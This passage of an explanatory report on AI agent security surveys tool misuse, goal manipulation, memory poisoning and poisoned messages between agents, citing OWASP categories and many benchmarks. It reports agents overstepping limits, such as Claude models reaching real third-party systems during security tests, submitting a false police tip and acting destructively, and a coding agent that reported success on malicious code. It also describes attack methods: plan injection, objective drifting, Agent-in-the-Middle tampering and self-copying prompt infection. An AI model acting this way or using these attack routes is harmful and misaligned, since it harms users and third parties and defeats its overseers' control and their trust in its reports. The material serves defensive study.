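Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. It considers them much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had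 connected them to the open internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in a test where Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. These were also hacking exercises with the model's usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in other tasks, such as booking travel.

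### Whether the definition should require an attacker

OWASP's Tool Misuse category (T2) requires an attacker. Cases without one can fall under Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours (T7), which can arise "without direct malicious input". The police tip doesn't fit T7 well, because Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. T7 also excludes random error, so no category clearly covers a booking agent that misreads a request and reserves 500 seats. OWASP lists the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a real database, under supply chain attacks, although its account mentions no attacker.

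The later Top 10 for agents appears broader. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Only the last suggests an attacker. Adversa AI's reading of ASI02 also includes misalignment.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool misuse" for almost the opposite set of cases. It applies the term to failures of execution, where the plan is reasonable but the agent passes the wrong argument, causes a destructive side effect or does something irreversible without asking. It lists wrong arguments as the most common kind. The paper classifies harm by its root cause, so it puts failures provoked by an attacker in a different category. The 500 seats would therefore count as tool misuse under this scheme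 only if no attacker caused the error, whereas T2 requires an attacker.

It seems better to define tool misuse as the harmful use of a permitted tool, and to record separately whether an attacker or an accident caused it. The booking system receives the same call either way, and a limit on seats per booking would stop it either way. Investigators may also need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. There is still a reasonable case for treating attacks as a separate category. An attacker looks for the most damaging argument and repeats whatever works, so an agent's accident rate is a poor guide to how it will fare under attack. Without a record of the cause, a rise in mistakes could also look like a rise in attacks.

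### Why a log can look clean

A basic log of tool calls records which account called which function, when, with what arguments and whether the call succeeded. In the customer service example, it would show a permitted lookup followed by a permitted email. To see the leak, a reviewer has to trace data between the calls to find that the email contained the lookup's output, and check the original request to find that no customer had asked for this. If one agent looked up the records and another sent the email, each agent's log shows only one of the two calls.

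The evidence of misuse may also be spread across sessions. OWASP describes an attacker who puts false information into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent acts on it in later sessions. A reviewer who examines only the session with the harmful tool call would find a memory that looks like any other.

Complete transcripts are better than lists of tool calls, but someone still has to find the relevant ones. Claude submitted the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Bot Mutiny reports that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Submitting a public form doesn't look like a break-in, so a reviewer would have to read what the model typed and notice that it was untrue.

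Anthropic's search for the more serious incidents initially missed one. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude had access, and did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Few companies that deploy agents could afford a search on that scale. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

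### How often agents misuse tools

A benchmark can also miss harmful calls if it grades what an agent writes instead of what its tools do. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its 600 test cases are split evenly among six types of attack or risky situation: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, hostile tool results, memory poisoning, attempts to extract private memories, and vague requests that invite an unsafe guess. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus), each under four sets of safety instructions, which makes 12,000 combinations.

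In the text test, another model judged whether the agent's answer complied with the attacker's aim. Without added safety instructions, the models' failure rates ranged from 9.0% to 44.2%. In a separate test, the agents had working tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of files, email, databases and other services. Software compared the sandbox before and after each run to check whether the agent had caused harm.

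The sandbox test found harm in 347 of the 12,000 combinations. In 291 of those 347, or 84%, the agent had passed the text test. That share is high partly because most combinations passed; Tian and colleagues count 1,834 text failures. Harm followed in roughly 3.1% of the combinations that failed the text test and 2.9% of those that passed, so the text result was almost useless for predicting harm.

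However, the two tests were run separately, so an agent did not necessarily write a safe answer and act harmfully in the same run. It may have behaved differently because the second test gave it working tools. The cases are also synthetic, and Tian and colleagues designed them to compare models under pressure, not to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Anthropic's tests of destructive actions in coding come closer to measuring misuse without an attacker. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the final version of that model failed 0.8% of the time in one evaluation, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another, testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, and Mythos Preview then behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate in the second test was more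 than 20 times as high as in the first.

During Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). At a rate of 0.01%, there would be 10,000 cases in 100 million completions, not counting any that monitoring missed.

No single benchmark is likely to settle which model is safest with tools. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they don't agree at all. They got 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, indirect injection and misaligned goals, but not errors in carrying out a reasonable plan. A travel company could therefore learn little from a model's good score about whether the model will book the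 right number of seats.

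## How an agent's goals and plans are manipulated

A changed goal is harder to undo than a single wrong action. If a booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one, somebody can cancel the extra 499. But suppose an attacker gets the repair shop's Mechanic agent to treat buying from one supplier as part of its job. The agent will order from that supplier for this car and the next, and it may stop comparing prices because that no longer helps it do the job. Each order looks reasonable by itself, and cancelling one doesn't change the agent's goal. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes agentic failures as bad outcomes more than bad output, and one reason it gives is that agents can keep operating across sessions and systems.

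### Where an agent's goal resides

A language-model agent has no separate component that holds its goal. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, write the context at step $t$, and the action that follows from it, as

$$c_t = [s, u, h_{<t}], \qquad a_t = f_\theta(c_t)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's task, and $h_{<t}$ is the history of earlier actions and their results. The model $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ learned in training, produces the next action $a_t$. The agent's goals at any step therefore depend on this text and on the tendencies the model learned in training. An outsider usually can't change $\theta$ but may be able to change some of the text.

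Plans, memories and assignments are all inputs to the same formula. A written plan is either part of the history or a file that the program reloads, just as it reloads stored memories. In a team, the orchestrator's assignment serves as $u$ for the agent that receives it.

| Where the goal is written | What a change affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every task the agent does, for every user | Until the developer corrects it |
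| User's task | The current task and any work delegated from it | Until the task ends |
| Written plan | The remaining steps | Until the agent finishes or makes a new plan |
| Stored memory | Any later task that retrieves it, sometimes for other users | Until someone deletes it |
| Orchestrator's assignment | The work of the agents that receive it | Until they finish, unless they store the result |

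The system prompt is usually the hardest of these for an outsider to reach. But the experiments in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used OpenCode, a coding agent that copies a project file into its system prompt. Anyone who can edit the project can therefore change the agent's standing instructions.

The wording of a goal can also change during a long task. When the history nears the context limit, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier steps and the agent continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a method for training agents to compact well, the summary covers the original goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most require the summary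 to include decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish a plan that the summarising model made up from a fact the agent had established earlier. If an attacker's text influenced the summary, the agent may mistake it for its own plan.

### OWASP's five scenarios

Gradual plan injection is one of five scenarios OWASP gives for goal manipulation (T6). An attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, and the agent moves away from its original objective while each step still seems logical. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, tests a similar attack called "objective drifting". In one example, a user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheaper products, and the attacker places text in product descriptions and search results that favours another aim, such as a particular brand. The attacker never states the malicious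 task outright, and each piece of text looks harmless alone. Objective drifting succeeded in 5.3% to 92.2% of cases, depending on the model.

In direct plan injection, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions and use a series of tools to leak data or send unauthorised emails. In indirect plan injection, a tool result contains hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for part of its goal. Both are hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt injection followed by tool misuse. If the agent sends one email and then returns to its task, prompt injection and tool misuse fully describe the attack. Goal manipulation is a useful additional category only if the agent's later decisions also change.

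The reflection loop exploits an agent's ability to review its own work. An attacker triggers endless or very deep self-analysis, and the agent uses up its resources without acting, though its objective may be unchanged. The scenario fits T6 because that category also covers "intent breaking", and the agent never carries out its intent. It would fit about as well under T4, OWASP's separate category for resource overload.

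In the last scenario, corrupted self-improvement, an attacker interferes with how an agent learns from experience, so its decisions get worse over time. If the agent saves written lessons, someone can find the bad one and delete it. If its developer instead retrains the model on the agent's past work, the change ends up in $\theta$, and deleting text will not remove it.

### The invoice agent

In *Agentic Threats*, a set of slides for the AI Agent Security Summit, Howe demonstrated goal manipulation on a deliberately insecure agent that approves or rejects invoices. The agent had a $20,000 limit and a goal of processing invoices quickly. It correctly rejected an invoice $1,000 over the limit, and rejected it again when Howe argued. Howe then asked how it made its decisions and appealed to its goal of working fast, and the agent approved the invoice.

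Howe's appeal changed how the agent ranked two aims that its developer had given it, without adding a tool or widening its permissions. The agent's job was to approve invoices, and this approval would have been correct for a smaller amount. The developer presumably meant the limit to hold however urgent an invoice was, but after the appeal the agent put urgency above the limit. Arguing may have failed because it challenged the limit directly, while the appeal gave the agent a reason that came from its own instructions.

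The agent at first rejected a second invoice, $1,500 over the limit, so the appeal had not permanently put speed above the limit. It approved the invoice after Howe mentioned the one it had just approved. Howe calls this step memory poisoning, although the earlier approval was real and acted more as a bad precedent than as a false record. The first approval alone is a borderline case of goal manipulation, which should affect several steps. The two approvals together fit better because the first bad decision became grounds for the second. One run with an agent built to be insecure does not show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

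Saebo and colleagues found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row with a rule in the system prompt, and put comments in the code that gave reasons to break the rule. In one setting, the rule was to use a cached login for speed, and the comments gave security reasons for checking the login again. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It showed little drift when the rule was meant to protect security and the comments gave speed as the reason to break it. The comments were most effective when they matched the model's existing values.

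Breaking that rule arguably made the code safer. But an attacker could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions, and some models also made the code less safe in response to comments. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped anonymising user records after reading comments that anonymised data was less useful. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because although some comments were friendly advice, the most severe were compliance notices containing direct orders, which are ordinary prompt injections.

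### How poisoned memory carries a goal into later sessions

A manipulated plan normally disappears when the task ends, but memory can preserve its effect. In Jiang and colleagues' memory-poisoning tests, the agent first reads an email, a code comment or a product description that contains a hidden claim about what the user likes. The memory system saves the claim as a user preference. In a later task, the program retrieves the preference because it seems relevant, and the agent uses it to justify an action it would normally refuse. In one example, the agent posts a file's contents publicly without filtering out private data, because its memory indicates that the user approves of automated uploads.

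This attack works partly because storing the claim removes the evidence of where it came from. The agent first read the claim in a stranger's email, which its training may have taught it to distrust, but by the second session the claim appears as a note about the user. A filter on incoming email would find nothing in that session because the hostile email is no longer in the context. The attack succeeded in 34.6% to 67.3% of cases across six models.

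A false memory can mislead an agent without changing its goal. OWASP describes an attacker who repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent records chartered flights as free. The agent is still trying to charge correctly for trips, but it has the wrong price. If the attacker had instead made it remember that the customer always wants a chartered flight, its goal would have changed. The distinction affects the repair, because a price can be checked against a price list, while only the customer can confirm a preference. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker puts a false refund policy into memory that several customer-service agents share, which harms customers who never dealt with the attacker.

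### Misalignment and unforced drift

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal, or the right goal by the wrong means, when nobody has attacked it. OWASP's category for misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) includes a stock-trading agent that breaks ethical and regulatory rules to meet the profit target its owner set. In goal drift, the agent gradually stops pursuing the objective it was given. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes drift from declining accuracy because an agent can carry out every step correctly while pursuing the wrong objective.

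OWASP's longer description of T7 begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection, although the wording of its summary table suggests that T7 excludes attackers. The newer Top 10 has a similar problem with Rogue Agents (ASI10). Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the category with misalignment and self-directed action, while the definition quoted by the newsletter Resilient Cyber covers "malicious or compromised" agents. An investigator therefore can't tell from the category code whether there was an attacker. A better test is to remove the suspicious text and run the task again several times. If the agent still goes wrong about as often, the text probably wasn't the cause.

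Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran an early experiment on drift with models from 2024. An agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. More forceful wording in the prompt reduced drift significantly. While designing the experiment, the researchers noticed that messages framed as a chance to be helpful, for example to pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. The appeal to speed worked on the invoice agent in a similar way.

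They also tested drift without outside pressure. The agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. Agents more often failed by keeping their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, which produced much less drift. Replacing it with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies produced more drift. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

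Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran it with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, and measured drift at each step as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in shares that suit the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. If the agent invests everything, the score is the fraction of the budget in shares that suit the competing goal, so an agent with a quarter of its money in those shares scores 0.25. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models scored zero for all 30 steps.

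The result changed when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Many of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Most models recovered better in a simulated hospital emergency room, where they had the simpler task of putting patients in order, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

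These results suggest that replacing a compromised agent with a stronger one may not undo an attack if the replacement reads the old agent's history. Correcting the system prompt may not be enough either. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Starting a new session without the old history is safer.

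Compaction also causes drift, by removing instructions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, collects user reports of agents that abandoned plans, dropped standing instructions or acted on plans still awaiting approval after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affected compliance with rules that agents reliably obeyed when the rules were visible. The decay in compliance was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms, probably because models also learn the safety norms in training, while the policies exist only in the context. When Chen kept the rules verbatim through compaction, violations fell to 0%, which is good evidence that the missing text had caused them.

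An agent can also lose track of a goal that is still in its context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this "binding drift" and uses "commitment drift" for cases where the intention has disappeared from the context. For example, commitment drift occurs if the Mechanic's context no longer mentions a customer's spending limit, while binding drift occurs if the limit is still there but the Mechanic applies it to the wrong car. Repeating the limit would fix the commitment drift but might not fix the binding drift.

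An attacker can exploit these weaknesses. Chen also tested attacks designed to make the summary leave out a rule. One model completely resisted a fixed version of the attack, but broke the rule 65% of the time once Chen optimised the text. The agent's behaviour afterwards could look just like drift that happens without an attack.

### Is goal manipulation only prompt injection?

OWASP treats goal manipulation (T6) as an extension of prompt injection, because an attacker can plant objectives that shift an agent's long-term reasoning. A sceptic could argue that the separate category is unnecessary. Apart from changes made in training, an agent's goals reach the model as text, so an attacker who changes a goal has usually injected text. Jiang and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as the route for objective drifting and memory poisoning, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security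 vendor's account of the August edition, treats injections that persist in memory as part of the prompt-injection problem.

In Jiang and colleagues' results, models that resisted either prompt injection or goal manipulation did not generally resist the other, which suggests that goal manipulation is more than prompt injection with a longer effect. In their "task injection" tests, the attacker tries to make the agent carry out a malicious task alongside the user's task, either with one message or over several turns. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

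| Model | Task injection, one message | Task injection, several turns | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 resisted injected tasks far better than Gemini 3 Flash did but was much easier to steer towards a different objective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injected task but acted on poisoned memories in more than a third of cases. The attacks used different tasks, so gaps between columns could partly reflect task difficulty, but that would not easily explain why GPT-5.1 did better than Gemini 3 Flash against one attack and worse against the other.

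On GPT-5.1, repeating the user's request at every round reduced the success rate of objective drifting from 73.7% to 31.0% but barely changed that of multi-turn task injection (21.5% to 20.8%). This suggests that the two attacks work differently once the attacker's text is in the agent's context. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results reduced the success rates to 7.8% and 2.8% respectively, so most of the text that shifted the agent's objective was still recognisable as an injection.

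Results from Menon and colleagues also support OWASP. They gave models a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal, to see which one the models would follow. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt, yet it drifted from its goal in several of the other tests. Training a model to rank instructions correctly may therefore do little to keep it to its goal over a long task.

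The sceptic is mostly right that attackers get in through prompt injection. The invoice agent is the clearest exception, because Howe made an appeal that a legitimate supplier might also make, and the slides call it a "bit of a stretch" to explain the attack as prompt injection. But prompt injection describes how an attack enters, while goal manipulation describes what it changes, and one attack can involve both. Blocking a hostile web page deals with the injection, but the agent may still have the altered plan in its history and a false preference in its memory.

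## How messages between agents are poisoned

Hostile text can also affect agents that never read it. Suppose someone posts a false notice online that a manufacturer has recalled a cheap brake part. The repair shop's Mechanic agent reads the notice and reports to the Shop Manager that the job needs the expensive part. The Shop Manager hasn't seen the notice, but it relies on the report because it came from its own Mechanic, and quotes the customer the higher price.

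### Three routes to a poisoned message

In tampering, an attacker forges a message between agents or alters a real one in transit. A hostile member is a participating agent that an attacker owns or has compromised. In an honest relay, an uncompromised agent reads hostile content and passes it on, as in the recall example.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Example in the repair shop | Closest OWASP codes |
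|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The connection, or a server that carries messages | Someone rewrites the Mechanic's report before the Shop Manager gets it | ASI07, T16, T12 |
| Hostile member | One of the agents | The supplier's owner has its agent lie about stock | T13, T12 |
| Honest relay | Something an agent will read | The Mechanic repeats a false recall notice | T12 |

T12 can apply to all three routes. T13 covers rogue agents, while T16 (protocol abuse) and the narrow reading of ASI07 concern the connections between agents. An attack through an honest relay needs no access to those connections. The message really comes from the Mechanic and arrives intact, so the Shop Manager would still be misled even if encryption and message signing both worked as intended.

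In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works and sort attackers by where they start. Some control only outside content or services, some are ordinary users, some control a member agent, and some control shared infrastructure such as a router or state store. In the review's main example, honest agents relay outside content to an agent that can run code or send email. Each step can pass a local check. The system may accept the content, the subtask may look reasonable, and the last agent may have permission to do what its immediate sender asks. The violation shows up only when someone traces the request back to its origin.

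### Why agents believe one another

A message from another agent arrives as text in the receiver's context. The program can check which agent sent it, but the model has to judge how much to trust it from little more than the sender's stated role and the wording. A message about worn brakes looks normal coming from a Mechanic agent, whether the agent inspected the car or copied the claim from a website.

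The wording of messages also changes as agents pass them on. When agents summarise what they read, they tend to keep a claim and drop its source. For example, "An unfamiliar website claims that the maker recalled this part" can become "the maker recalled this part". Yang and colleagues list translation, summarisation, updates to shared state and delegation as points where a message can lose its origin, purpose or authority.

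Orchestrators also use agents' reports to decide which agent to call next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator bases its decision on the metadata. If a subagent reports that it could not open a file, a good orchestrator looks for another way to open it. An attacker who can influence the report can therefore redirect the work without changing the user's request.

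Every multi-agent system has to leave some messages unchecked, because there would be little point in delegating if the orchestrator repeated all of its subagents' work to protect itself.

### How far models check their teammates

Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (June 2026) measured how many checks models make when they must pay for each one. Four agents play a series of games in which they must find a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. An agent can pay one coin to inspect a puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one of them at random.

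Three of the agents ran the model under test. The fourth followed a script, which let Chen control how reliable it was. Chen compared the results with those of the same model playing without memory of earlier games, to separate trust in a known teammate from the model's general caution.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable teammate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
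| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% (not statistically significant) |

The four more capable models all learned to check much less, which was usually sensible. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and had the worst score in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for not acting.

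The models started checking more again after the scripted teammate gave wrong answers, but they targeted the extra checks differently. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that teammate, up from 7% with no memory, while the two Claude models spread their extra checks across the whole team. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, about the same as after a single failure.

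An attacker might exploit this with a hostile agent that behaves well for a while and then lies only occasionally. Chen did not test that. The scripted teammate made mistakes without trying to persuade anyone, the game attached an unusually explicit penalty to checking, and there were only five runs per model with the reliable teammate. Still, the results suggest that a teammate's good record makes a capable model less vigilant, which would help an attacker who takes over an agent that already has a good record.

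### Tampering with messages in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can read and alter the messages one agent receives, but cannot change the agents, their tools or the messages sent to other agents. The attacker knows the task but not the system's layout or which models it uses. A separate language model reads the intercepted messages, writes text to mislead the victim, and adjusts that text based on how well the previous attempt worked.

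The main tests used GPT-4o for all the agents, including the attacker's, in two software toolkits, AutoGen and Camel. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, lower agents discuss the task and report to the agents above them. In a complete group, every agent can talk to every other, and in the random layout, the connections change with each task. The table gives attack success rates in AutoGen.

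| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Make the system refuse a biology question | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

Discussion helped against wrong answers but did little against the other two aims. He et al. suggest that other agents easily notice a wrong answer, but an extra function doesn't stop the program from doing its job, so they don't object to it. This is worrying for code review by agents, because malicious code usually comes with working code.

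In some cases, the victim's position mattered more than the layout. In the complete group, the attack changed 43.9% of biology answers when it targeted the second speaker and 95.3% when it targeted the third, who spoke last. In the tree, the success rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the victim was one of the upper agents. An attack works better on an agent close to the final decision, where fewer others can object.

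He and colleagues also varied how persuasive the attacker's text was, using claims of expertise, better evidence and a firmer tone. In the complete group, the success rate for changing answers rose from 13.6% at the lowest level of persuasiveness to 30.3% and then 43.9%. The attacker's access was the same each time, so the difference came from the wording. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that the wording of a message affects how much authority it carries with a model.

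The researchers then attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack's success rate ranged from 75.7% to 100%. In ChatDev, it was 0% when the victim was the chief executive or chief product officer, and 45.4% to 69.3% when it was the chief technology officer or programmer. The researchers attribute ChatDev's lower rates to its practice of specifying the goal and output of each phase. Another likely reason is that the first two roles don't take part in writing code, so a request to add a function must pass through other agents to reach those who do.

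Tampering with messages requires much more access than planting text on a website. It is most plausible when agents run on different companies' servers and their messages cross networks that neither company fully controls. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and He and colleagues found that stronger models resisted better. Their percentages probably don't apply to current systems, though the effects of position and wording may well persist.

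### Honest agents that relay hostile text

Triedman and colleagues studied attackers who control only a web page or file. When a user asks the system to read it, an agent encounters planted text that looks like a routine error report. The orchestrator tries to solve the apparent problem by calling another agent, which runs the attacker's program. The attack requires no malicious agent and no unusual request from the user.

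The tests covered three toolkits (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attack through a malicious web page counted as successful if the system would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues report success rates of 45% to 64%, averaged across models. Simple averages of their results for each model range from about 49% to 77%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the attack clearly worked often.

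When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run malicious code, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. When the request came through the relay, the code ran in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the set-up. One agent's refusal also didn't stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, labelled it dangerous, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noted that the code was malicious but didn't pass this warning to the orchestrator. It reported success instead, and the orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

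Triedman and colleagues argue that this is a different attack from indirect prompt injection, partly because three known injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. That comparison shows that those templates were a poor fit for these systems, but not that the systems resisted injection in general. Planted text that leads a model to do what the attacker wants still fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. The attack is new in its target, the orchestrator's way of recovering from errors, and it can succeed even when no single agent would obey an obvious command.

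#### Text that copies itself

A false report only has to reach the orchestrator, but some attacks need several agents in turn. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that planted text could reach them if agents copied it into their own messages. They compared this with text that did not copy itself, using 360 pairs, each made up of a user request and an attack meant to spread scams, malware or false content. They also tested data theft, which required a document reader, a database agent and a coding agent to cooperate.

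The advantage of self-copying depended on how much of the message history each agent could see. When every agent saw the full history, malicious text could reach later agents without copying itself. When each agent saw only part of the history, text that did not copy itself rarely compromised more than two agents. Self-copying text spread further, though restricting the history reduced its success by about 20%. With the full history, copying made data theft less reliable as the number of agents grew, probably because each agent had to copy the text accurately as well as do its part of the theft.

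In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o because that model carried out the planted instructions more accurately when it followed them. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had often ignored the planted text, while GPT-3.5 was more likely to make errors or do nothing. Greater capability can therefore help an attacker if resistance doesn't improve at the same pace. The finding may not apply to today's models, whose developers train them to ignore injected instructions.

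#### Six agents and 14 kinds of attack

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared the main routes for attacking a system that analyses financial documents. In this system, an orchestrator coordinates agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls content that at least one agent processes, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

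Attacks through tool results succeeded most often (43%), followed by attacks through messages between agents (31%), manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination (28%) and direct user input (19%). Among the message attacks, the most successful was an agent's reply that contained instructions for the next agent (36%). Messages formatted to look like system instructions succeeded 34% of the time, which again suggests that agents can treat a message as authoritative because of how it looks.

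These figures probably overstate the risk from current systems. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three models' success rates for each kind of attack. Reporting the highest rate raises the result even if the models are equally vulnerable. If each model's true rate were 30%, the highest of three results from 50 attempts each would average about 35% by chance. The 31% average also may not be any single model's average, because the highest rates could come from different models.

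It is also unclear how far the 31% success rate for messages applies to an outsider, because some of these attacks start with an agent that is already compromised. If the 31% assumes such an agent, and an outsider must first compromise one through a tool result, which succeeds 43% of the time, the chance of completing both steps would be about 13%, assuming they are independent.

#### A forged approval

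A newer experiment, in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It used a chain with a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator that reviews proposed actions, and an Executor that carries them out. The Researcher and Validator ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The attacker planted a document containing a false claim that somebody had already approved the action. The Researcher relayed the claim, and the Validator had to decide on the action without knowing the claim's source.

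The Validator approved none of the 24 unsafe actions in three tries each, though a test this small can't rule out occasional failures. But the false approval also led it to block 59% of legitimate tasks in one set of runs and 49% in another. When a separate step removed the false claims first, the Validator blocked only 7%. An attacker could therefore have stopped much of the legitimate work without getting an unsafe action approved.

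In their other attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything. Nothing else checked the actions, so the Executor carried out every unsafe one. This 100% rate follows from the design. It shows what happens when a powerful agent relies on a single reviewer that has been compromised, not how easy it is to compromise one.

### How a support ticket reached a more powerful agent

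In the best-documented product case, an uncompromised agent passed on malicious instructions. It involved ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support and other internal work. ServiceNow's Now Assist feature lets agents find and recruit one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to access data that an ordinary user could not read.

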